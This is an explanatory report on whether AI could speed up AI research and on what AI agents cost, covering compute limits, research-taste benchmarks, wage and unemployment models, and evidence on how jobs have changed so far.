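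The researchers then measured computing power by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest models. This reversed the result, because those models grew faster than computing power became cheaper. If, for example, the price of computing power halves but the largest model needs ten times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. If wages only double, experiments have become more expensive relative to staff, and a company that still spends a growing share of its budget on them apparently can't replace them with labour. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

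The choice between these models depends on whether small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. If researchers can always test an idea at a thousandth of full size, and those tests can stay small as the largest AI models grow, that growth does not matter much. If the tests have to grow too, computing power becomes a severe limit. AI could loosen this limit by getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

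The data are not enough to answer the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and 10% on final training runs. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The higher estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power. When they used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

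METR's assessment of Anthropic is some evidence against the tightest limits. With σ at 0.5, equal weights and λ at 0.6, unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about 1.5 times as fast. METR's figures imply that AI has already made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Either the limit is looser, or METR has credited AI with gains that came from a larger budget for experiments.

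### Scale, retraining and data

Some software improvements may be useful only at a larger scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others showing that software progress has been much faster for large models than for small ones. If that continues, automated researchers could find many better methods that bring little benefit until the company has more chips. The need for chips would slow an acceleration, because building data centres takes far longer than writing code. It would be less likely to stop one, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and better AI brings in revenue to buy more.

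Retraining is another delay, because AI researchers do not benefit from some discoveries until the company trains a new model. Suppose a training run takes 100 days and software efficiency has quadrupled since the last one. The company can train for another 100 days and use the whole gain to make the model more capable, or train for 50 days and still get a model equivalent to one trained with twice the computing power of the last run. Runs can therefore get shorter as research speeds up, but only if the company accepts a smaller improvement from each. Some gains do not require a new model, such as cheaper ways of running an existing one or better tools for its agents.

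Data could be a more lasting obstacle. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of the gains credited to better algorithms come from better data. A company can gain from filtering out bad text only once. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are easier to keep producing, and AI could help to design them. These tasks work best where a program can check the answer, so Cunningham and colleagues think that near-term acceleration is more likely to be narrow, in software, mathematics and similar work, than broad. Office work might change much less than AI research for a while.

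Even within AI research, agents may exhaust the easiest gains first. If a company's code uses its chips at half their maximum efficiency, perfect code can only double their output. A company could report a large speed-up while its agents make these easy gains, then see progress slow again.

### Evidence on research taste

Better research taste is the most direct way around a shortage of computing power, since a company that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them. The AI Futures Model relies heavily on this. Until recently there was little evidence of how good AI's taste was or how fast it was improving.

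*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which P-Zero Research published in October, gives a model a fixed research problem and asks it to design experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The same separate coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so that a model does not score well just because it codes well. Twenty-four human experts took part, and the test compares the model's score on each of eight unpublished problems with the best expert attempt. If the model reaches the expert's score with half the computing power, its research taste counts as twice as good.

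The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing power than the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If it applied to all of a company's experiments, it would raise the ceiling in the example with σ at 0.5 from 2 to 4.6. If it kept doubling every three months for another year, it would reach about 37, and computing power would hardly limit research.

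There are good reasons not to extend the trend that far. Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final scores, with performance still doubling only every 14.6 months. Both results can be true if scores flatten out as computing power increases. Suppose an expert gains five points for each doubling of computing power. A model that finishes just six points ahead could have matched the expert with less than half the computing power. The experiments were also small, limited to 40 hours on a single leading AI chip, so they don't show whether the models' taste would be as good in experiments thousands of times larger.

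TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, and other tests suggest that choosing a problem is harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals using only the literature up to 2025, then compared them with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that research but were far behind on concrete approaches. However, this test rewards predicting what researchers will do, so it could give a low score to a proposal better than anything they published.

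The same division appears in political science. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to choose better questions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) answers no, based on early evidence from a new Epoch AI test.

These results suggest that AI is already good at choosing the next experiment but worse at choosing which problems are worth working on. A company could still speed up its research a lot if a few senior people chose the problems and AI did the rest. But those people would become the bottleneck, and progress could not keep accelerating until AI got better at choosing problems too.

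### What the next year could show

A mild acceleration would be almost impossible to detect within a year. If each doubling took 0.93 times as long as the last, doubling times would fall from 6 months to 5.6 and then 5.2, a change much smaller than the measurement error. A strong acceleration would be visible, with doubling times falling from 6 months to 4.5 and then 3.4 if λ were 0.6 and β were 0.2, a ratio within Davidson's range.

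The best evidence for continued acceleration would be another large rise in Anthropic's pace, from about twice its old rate to three or four times, without faster growth in its computing power for experiments. Davidson's case would be stronger still if models also did well on taste tests that used much larger experiments or let them choose the problem. The best evidence for a bottleneck would be staff becoming several times more productive again while models kept improving at about the present rate. In that case, computing power, data or the choice of problems would probably be holding research back.

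Outsiders can make these comparisons only if companies publish how much computing power they use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier test, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Asking about ten times the staff would be more informative. With twice the staff and the same computing power, research effort rises 1.3-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.5-fold if it is 2, and few managers could tell the difference. With ten times the staff, it rises 1.8-fold if the elasticity is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if it is 2.

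## What agents cost, and what that would do to wages and unemployment

Faster research would make agents more capable, but an employer has a financial reason to replace a worker only if an agent does the work for less. A model's advertised price understates the cost of using an agent, because someone also has to check its work and redo it when it fails.

### The cost of a finished task

Suppose a person does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. The average cost of getting one task done is then:

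cost = agent run + checking + (1 − success rate) × cost by hand

The dollar amounts and checking times in this example are invented. A task takes a person four hours and costs $300, or $75 an hour. An agent run costs $10 and succeeds 46% of the time, the rate OpenAI reported for its agents on research tasks of two to four hours. Checking the result takes half an hour, or $37.50. If a person does the task whenever the agent fails, the average cost is 10 + 37.50 + 0.54 × 300, or about $210, so the agent saves the employer 30%. If checking takes two hours, the average cost rises to about $322, and the employer would do better without the agent.

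| | Run | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person only | – | – | – | $300 |
| Agent with half an hour of checking | $10 | $37.50 | $162 | $209.50 |
| Agent with two hours of checking | $10 | $150 | $162 | $322 |
| Free agent, half an hour of checking | $0 | $37.50 | $162 | $199.50 |
| Agent that costs $100 a run, half an hour of checking | $100 | $37.50 | $162 | $299.50 |
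| Agent that succeeds 79% of the time, half an hour of checking | $10 | $37.50 | $63 | $110.50 |

Making the agent free would save another $10 a task, while raising its success rate to 79% would save $99. The price of a run matters much more once it approaches $100, at which point using the agent no longer saves money.

Running the agent again after a failure may not help, because repeated attempts usually have the same outcome. If two attempts have the same outcome 83% of the time, an agent that has failed once will succeed on its second try only about 16% of the time. The second try costs $47.50, including checking, and saves about $47 on average, so the employer gains nothing.

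The example also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the employer $2,000, the average cost rises from $210 to about $301. People make expensive mistakes too, so an employer should compare the agent's undetected errors with a worker's. But because missed errors can add so much to the cost, firms may adopt agents quickly for work that is easy to check, such as code with good automatic tests, and slowly for work where an error can stay hidden for months.

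### What agents cost now

The length of tasks that agents can do has grown very fast, and so has the computing power they use. The philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) whether agents were getting cheaper or more expensive relative to people. He divides the cost of attempting a task as long as the agent's 50% time horizon by the hours a person would need to do it. If both the horizon and the cost of reaching it triple each year, this hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

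Ord estimated these costs from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with its budget. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their most economical, xAI's Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. Near the limit of what they could do, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350, nearly three times the engineer's rate, on tasks it failed half the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

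Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, in which case real use of agents will fall increasingly behind METR's trend. But the chart covered few models, and METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newest ones from the price of an older, particularly expensive model.

A critic recalculated the costs from METR's public data and reached the opposite conclusion to Ord's. Ord divides the largest budget allowed for any task by the model's time horizon, but models need that budget mainly for tasks much longer than the horizon. GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 a task to reach a horizon of one to two hours, but its successful runs on tasks of that length cost a median of $1.29. For the best models in early 2026, a successful run on a task near the model's time horizon cost about 3% of a person's pay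 for the same task, and this percentage had not risen as models improved.

The recalculation also shows that a fixed level of ability has been getting cheaper. Even counting only runs that cost less than 1/32 of a person's pay, the time horizon doubled about every three months, so a task too hard for agents on that budget one year was often within reach the next. The critic's method probably somewhat understates what agents cost, because agents may succeed mainly at the tasks that need the least computing and because the method leaves out human checking. Still, on METR's tasks, the cost of computing looks like a small obstacle compared with failures and checking. At 3% of a person's pay, a run on the $300 task would cost $9.

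Research is more expensive to automate because the agents' experiments also cost money. METR (2026) proposed in July measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people give better value than the agent. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. It then had agents try to beat a record from March 2026, in which training took about 86 seconds.

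The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were statistical noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did make training faster, but their expenditure horizons were at most about $3,000, and METR estimates that people could speed up training by only a little over 1% for that money. Agents find some improvements cheaply and then run out of ideas, so doubling their budget doesn't double the gain. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so cheaper models would hardly have reduced the bill. METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments, and it tested agents without a person to direct them. If agents kept giving better value at every budget across all the leading companies' research, that would be automated AI research by many definitions.

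At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in the autumn of 2026, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. If a researcher costs the company $4,000 a day, an invented figure, AI at list prices pays for itself only if it makes the researcher at least 1.6 times as productive. OpenAI doesn't have to pay list prices for its own models, so its true cost is probably lower, but it isn't zero, because chips that serve researchers can't serve customers at the same time.

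A model that is cheaper to run can cost more per finished task. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Amazon's Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If each model succeeded at that rate on the $300 task, with half an hour of checking, and a run cost $10 with Opus and $1 with Ergo, a finished task would cost about $93 with Opus and $144 with Ergo. At the same price ratio, Ergo would be cheaper only if an Opus run cost more than about $67. Ergo makes more sense for tasks that a person could also do cheaply, or where a program can spot failures and pass them to a better model.

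On a large project, AI can cost far less than the labour it saves. GitHub spent about $120,000 on AI to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent, according to Engineer's Codex in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). That is about 15 cents a line for more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer did most of the work in three and a half months, with help from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, eight engineers would have cost $2 million to $4 million over that time. But a rewrite suits agents unusually well, because the old program shows what the new one should do.

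### When an agent's cost limits a wage

Suppose an agent can do everything a bookkeeper does, equally well, for $8 an hour, including the cost of checking its work. Firms that can use the agent then have no reason to pay a bookkeeper more than $8 an hour. If the agent's cost halves every year, that limit falls to $1 after three years. The limit applies only if the agent can do the whole job. If a person must still do a tenth of the work, the firm still needs a bookkeeper, whose pay could rise.

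Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen if AI could do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Under competition, the wage for any work that people and AI both do is:

wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to do the same work

People therefore earn the most from whichever of their skills takes the most computing power to reproduce. If it takes 2 units of computing power to reproduce an hour of someone's bookkeeping and 20 to reproduce an hour of their negotiating, and a unit costs $2, they can earn $4 an hour as a bookkeeper or $40 as a negotiator.

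In Restrepo's model, wages stay above zero and on average end up higher than before such AI existed, but they stop rising with the economy. Suppose everyone's work is worth 60 units of computing power and machines supply another 40, so people receive 60% of income. If the machines' computing power grows a hundredfold, to 4,000 units, output becomes about 40 times as large. People are paid the same as before, but their share of income falls to about 1.5%.

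One reply is that computing power is still scarce. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's computing power for AI at about 10²² operations a second in 2025. That is enough to run between 10,000 and a million brains, while the United States has more than 160 million workers. If computing power grew 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, it would match the American workforce in four to eight years. The brain may be a poor guide to how much computing power agents need, and better software would shorten that time. But until computing power is plentiful, its owners will use it where it earns most, and an agent could cost too much to replace most workers.

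Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, AI should do the work in which its lead is largest and leave the rest to people, even if it is better than them at everything. People can therefore still find work, but the principle doesn't guarantee good pay. Suppose a unit of computing power can do an hour of bookkeeping or earn $50 in drug research. Using it for bookkeeping means giving up the $50, so a firm would pay a bookkeeper up to $50 for that hour. If computing power becomes so plentiful that its next best use earns $2, the firm would pay the bookkeeper at most $2.

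Restrepo also doubts that AI and people would share the work for long. Some work is essential to growth, such as producing energy, moving goods and advancing science. If people did half of this work and machines did the other half, the machines' half could keep expanding, but the fixed supply of human labour would limit growth. It would then be worth automating people's half too. People would keep only work that the economy can grow without, and perhaps not all of that. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and customer support.

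In Fortune's (2026) summary, much of this work "simply isn't important enough to bother replacing". That would protect jobs more than wages. In the model, people keep such work only because they do it for less than the computing power would cost, and their pay falls as more workers crowd into it. Even this protection may be small where agents are already cheap, as in customer support.

Some customers may insist on a human worker. Restrepo replies that enough computing power can make up for the missing human touch, and asks whether a patient would choose a human therapist over an AI that is always available and works like a team of the world's best experts. This argument works if the patient wants to get better, but it is weaker if customers are paying specifically for a person to do the work, as at a concert or a religious service. No amount of computing power could fully replace the person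 in those cases, and pay for such work could rise as customers grew richer. It is not known how many people could earn a living this way.

Physical work may also stay with people for longer. Moravec's paradox is the observation that walking and handling objects, which people find easy, can take far more computing than mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* assumes that essential physical tasks need more computing than office tasks. If the amount they need is large enough relative to the supply, people keep doing these tasks for a long time, and labour keeps a positive share of income while the economy grows.

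In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them and assume that automation moves steadily up the ranking. If there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be, as the brain's finite capacity suggests, machines will eventually be able to do all of them; otherwise, some work will always remain that only people can do. Korinek and Suh also find that wages can change dramatically long before machines can do everything.

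### The Anthropic Institute's model

Restrepo's paper describes where an economy might end up, without dates. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the United States up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published it, and Anthropic sells the kind of agents the paper is about. Restrepo has also been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. A company that sells AI benefits when investors and customers expect large effects, which is a reason to check the paper's assumptions carefully. This is fairly easy to do because the paper lists its equations and sources, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets anyone enter other numbers.

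The economists divide workers into two groups. In their model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of workers. Everyone else, from electricians to cleaners, feels the effects indirectly. The economists describe three scenarios: modest, substantial and extreme. The substantial one illustrates how the model works.

By 2030, AI can help with or take over 30% of the economy's tasks, and people use it 40% of the time they could, so it is involved in 12% of all work. In mid-2026 the figures were 14% and 10%, so AI was involved in 1.4% of all work. The 14% comes from records of how people use Claude at work, and the 10% is a judgement based on government surveys of firms.

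Where people use AI, the work becomes 57% more productive, a gain of 0.45 in natural logarithms. Labour receives 60% of income at the start, so the rise in productivity for the whole economy is roughly:

0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45 ≈ 3%

GDP rises more, to about 8% above what it would be without AI, because firms buy a lot of extra equipment and computing power to do the automated work.

In this scenario, three-quarters of firms' AI use replaces workers and the rest assists them. Firms create one new task for people for every four that AI takes over, so the net loss is 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75, or nearly 7% of the tasks people do.

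Some cognitive workers therefore have to find jobs in other occupations. The economists assume that a month spent looking for work in the other occupational group is only 8% as effective as a month spent looking in one's own. They estimate from census data that the figure is normally 17%, but they chose a lower one because people displaced by AI would be competing with many others for jobs that may not exist yet.

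Each year, pay in cognitive occupations falls by half of the remaining gap between its current level and the level at which everyone there would have a job. While pay is above that level, firms lay people off. Pay in the other occupations rises, because people want more building and care work as the economy grows richer, and AI has not made those workers more productive. Labour's share of income falls, because the money that firms used to pay workers for the automated tasks now goes to the owners of machines.

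| In 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
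| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other occupations, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | – | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

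The first four rows are assumptions, and the rest are results. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and co-author Peter McCrory, an economist, told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the scenarios "are not predetermined". Answers from Anthropic's survey of American adults gave median results close to the substantial scenario, because respondents expected capable AI but only moderate use of it. They also thought a displaced worker would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with about three months for a normal job search.

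In the extreme scenario, unemployment is within the 10% to 20% range that Dario Amodei warned of. Total pay is about the same as without AI, because labour gets a much smaller share of a much larger economy (0.452 × 1.324 ≈ 0.6). Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital.

### What makes the scenarios so different

AI does 7.5 times as much work in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the net loss of tasks that people do is 27 times as large, at 27% rather than 1%. Most of the additional difference comes from what the economists assume about how firms use AI. In the modest scenario, half of AI use assists workers, and new tasks make up for half of those lost. In the extreme scenario, AI nearly always replaces the worker, and no new tasks make up for the losses.

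None of these figures for 2030 is an estimate from past data, although some of the modest ones resemble recent history. The economists based the 50% on ordinary Claude chats, in about half of which the user seems to delegate a whole task. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the share is about three-quarters. One new task for every two automated is roughly the rate in the American economy between 1987 and 2017. From 1947 to 1987, new tasks appeared about as fast as old ones disappeared.

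The speed of adoption matters as much as what AI can do, because the model multiplies the two. If AI could do 50% of tasks but firms used it for those tasks only 20% of the time, it would do 10% of all work, less than in the substantial scenario. The three scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027, so slow change in 2026 does not rule any of them out.

Korinek and colleagues also tested two assumptions that are the same in all three scenarios. One is how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres, when the return on it rises. The other is how quickly pay for cognitive work adjusts. The next table shows the results for the extreme scenario, with a dash where they report none.

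| Version of the extreme scenario | GDP | Average wage | Cognitive wage | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | +32.4% | +9.7% | −11.5% | 11.9% |
| Capital is harder to add | +21.3% | −9.2% | – | – |
| Capital is unlimited at the usual return | +43.3% | +30.1% | – | – |
| Cognitive pay adjusts immediately | +36.6% | +1.6% | −42.2% | 3.1% |
| Cognitive pay adjusts very slowly | +29.2% | +11.9% | +2.8% | 15.2% |

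With the same AI and the same adoption, unemployment ranges from 3.1% to 15.2% depending only on how quickly pay falls. If pay falls immediately, almost everyone has a job, but cognitive workers earn 42% less than they would have without AI, so low unemployment would not mean they were doing well. Amodei could be right about how much work AI will take over and still be wrong about unemployment.

Scarce computing power protects workers in Restrepo's argument but lowers the average wage in the Anthropic Institute's model. Restrepo's firms choose between people and machines, so expensive computing makes people more attractive to employ. In the Anthropic Institute's model, the scenario fixes how much work AI does. Firms therefore keep using AI as capital, including computing power, becomes more expensive, and the owners of the scarce capital take more of the gains. A firm would return to human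 workers only if the cost of capital rose, relative to pay, by more than the productivity gain from AI. In the extreme scenario, that would take a rise of about 120%, but the relative cost rises by only about 50% even when capital is hard to add.

In the model, a data centre is also like any other capital, but a shortage of AI chips might raise the price of agents far more than the cost of offices or factories. If agents became too expensive, employers would use fewer of them, an argument Frank Flight of Citadel Securities made against the CitriniResearch scenario. The Anthropic Institute's results therefore apply better if running an agent costs a few per cent of a person's pay than if it costs nearly as much as the person.

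### What the model leaves out

In the model, people who lose their jobs keep looking until they find work, but some would actually give up, which would lower both unemployment and labour force participation. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect participation to fall. The model also probably understates what displaced workers lose, because it assumes that everyone in an occupational group earns the same wage. A laid-off manager who becomes a carer immediately earns as much as experienced carers do. Studies of past layoffs find that displaced workers usually take a pay cut of 10% to 20% in their next job, with losses concentrated among those who change occupation.

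The model doesn't let falling incomes reduce spending and cause further layoffs, so it can't be used to test the spiral that CitriniResearch described. It also leaves out rapid progress in robots, which is largely why it stops in 2030. Robots could do some of the manual work that displaced office workers move into, and would remove much of the 34% rise in pay for other occupations.

The model accounts for automated AI research only through its assumptions. AI makes scientific research more productive, but even in the extreme scenario this adds only 0.6% to the economy's stock of ideas by 2030, because research takes decades to have its full effect and much of it still depends on physical work. The economists consider 0.6% a likely lower bound, because in their model research never improves AI. Someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 has to estimate how much more work AI could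 then do by 2030 and how quickly firms would let AI do it, and enter those figures by hand.

The extreme scenario produces enough income to compensate the people who lose income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' income to its level without AI. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. Jack Clark of Anthropic told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that "policymakers should get ready to spend". But governments have never made transfers of that size in response to a new technology, and American regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports mostly received no compensation.

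Compensating workers who lose income is harder to afford if AI replaces many people without making the work much cheaper. The economists modeled a mixed scenario in which AI is as capable and as widely used as in the substantial scenario, but replaces workers as often as in the extreme one, creates no new tasks and leaves displaced workers with just as much difficulty moving to other work. They also assumed that capital is hard to add. In this scenario, GDP rises by 7.2%, but total pay falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP, and restoring cognitive workers' income would take 84% of the GDP gain.

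## What has happened to jobs so far

By late 2026, American employers were hiring fewer young people for the office jobs most exposed to AI, but nobody had measured large job losses across the economy. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Researchers disagree about how much AI has reduced the hiring of young people.

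### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from a Stanford study of payroll records, first published in August 2025. The latest version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, all at firms that use ADP for payroll. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into five groups.

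Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups it rose by about 10%. For every 100 exposed jobs at the start, there would now be 110 if they had kept pace, but there are only 89:

89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than it would have been. The same calculation gave 15% with data up to July 2025. The first version of the study reported 13%, but that figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so the rise from 13% to 19% overstates the change since then.

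Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the same two exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Firms hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs but did not lay them off at a higher rate than before. Base pay barely changed, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed jobs.

The strongest sign that AI is involved is that the decline in young people's employment varies with how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the model does a task for the user or helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude mostly does the task. Where it mostly helps, their employment did not fall in the same way, and workers over 40 made small gains. The decline was also steepest in the states that use Claude most. These are correlations, and Brynjolfsson and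 colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

Education is the biggest complication. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is 18 percentage points, but it shrinks to 9 when the researchers adjust for how many workers in each occupation have a degree. If the market for graduates is weak for reasons other than AI, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, in which case this adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

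### Studies that found little or nothing

Denmark has unusually good data because researchers can link survey answers to government records of pay and hours. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. They compared changes in pay and hours for workers who adopted chatbots with changes for those who did not, a method called difference-in-differences.

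They found no effect on either. The updated abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out effects larger than 2% two years after adoption, even for heavy users and people early in their careers. However, the March 2026 version of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that most Danish employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots in some form and that workers said they were more productive.

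According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age in Danish data as in the American payrolls, but the changes at a firm were unrelated to whether it encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI were the cause, firms that promote it should have cut back on young workers more than other firms did. This is the best single piece of evidence against blaming AI, but it isn't decisive. Firms may stop hiring juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, before they have adopted much of it. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a weak measure of adoption, since it covers everything from tidying up emails to automating a department.

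The Budget Lab at Yale has looked for effects of AI on the whole American workforce. Its first study, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, found that the mix of occupations had stayed mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. A later study allowed for other differences between occupations exposed to AI and those not exposed, and still found no link between exposure and total employment. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 found no connection between AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*.

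*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) studies the group many people expected AI to hurt first, using June to August 2026 data from the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey. Recent graduates' unemployment rate had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking makes the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

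Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November, reports that unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations who are out of work take longer to find a new job, but those in work are not losing their jobs faster. In February, Martha Gimbel of the Budget Lab told Fortune (2026) that a big effect from AI would show up as massive changes in the mix of jobs and in how long exposed workers stay unemployed. Kaymak found a modest increase in how long they stay unemployed, but massive changes in the mix of jobs have not appeared.

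### Missing office jobs and shrinking call centres

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US published an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if they had kept growing at their 2005 to 2019 trend. That trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, but there are about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

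White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The estimate of about 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs combines this loss with 800,000 jobs that the trend predicted but that were never added. The second part is reliable only if the trend was a good forecast.

The researchers say employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements that were for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. They caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of this decline. The decline began in spring 2023, long before agents could do much office work by themselves, so AI is unlikely to have started it, though it may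 have prolonged it.

Call centres are a better place to look for displacement, because chatbots can already do much of the work. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

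Yet contact centres and business process firms in the Philippines, which handle calls for much of the world, added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to their industry association (*The Straits Times*, *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026).

Both figures could be right. The association counts other outsourced office work as well as calls, and it has an interest in reporting good news. Firms in rich countries may also be moving some calls abroad while they automate others. An AI agent that costs $10 per hour of calls, for example, would undercut an American worker who costs $20 but not a Filipino worker who costs $6. If this is happening, Philippine growth is weak evidence that those jobs are safe, because they could go once the agent's cost falls below $6.

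### How a large fall can disappear

National figures can look healthy while one group does badly. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, work out by how much. Among people aged 20 to 24, the share in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025. This age group makes up about 9% of the labour force, so even if everyone affected became unemployed, the national rate would rise by less than a tenth of a point:

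0.09 × 0.9 ≈ 0.08 percentage points

The next table extends the calculation to larger falls, using an imaginary labour force of 10,000 people. About 900 of them are aged 20 to 24, and 148 of those work in the most exposed occupations. The last column shows the result if half of the people affected find other work or leave the labour force. Leaving the labour force itself changes the rate very slightly.

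| Fall in employment in the exposed young group | Jobs lost | Rise in unemployment if all keep looking | Rise if only half stay unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, as in the Dallas study | 8 | 0.08 points | 0.04 points |
| 19%, the Stanford gap | 28 | 0.28 points | 0.14 points |
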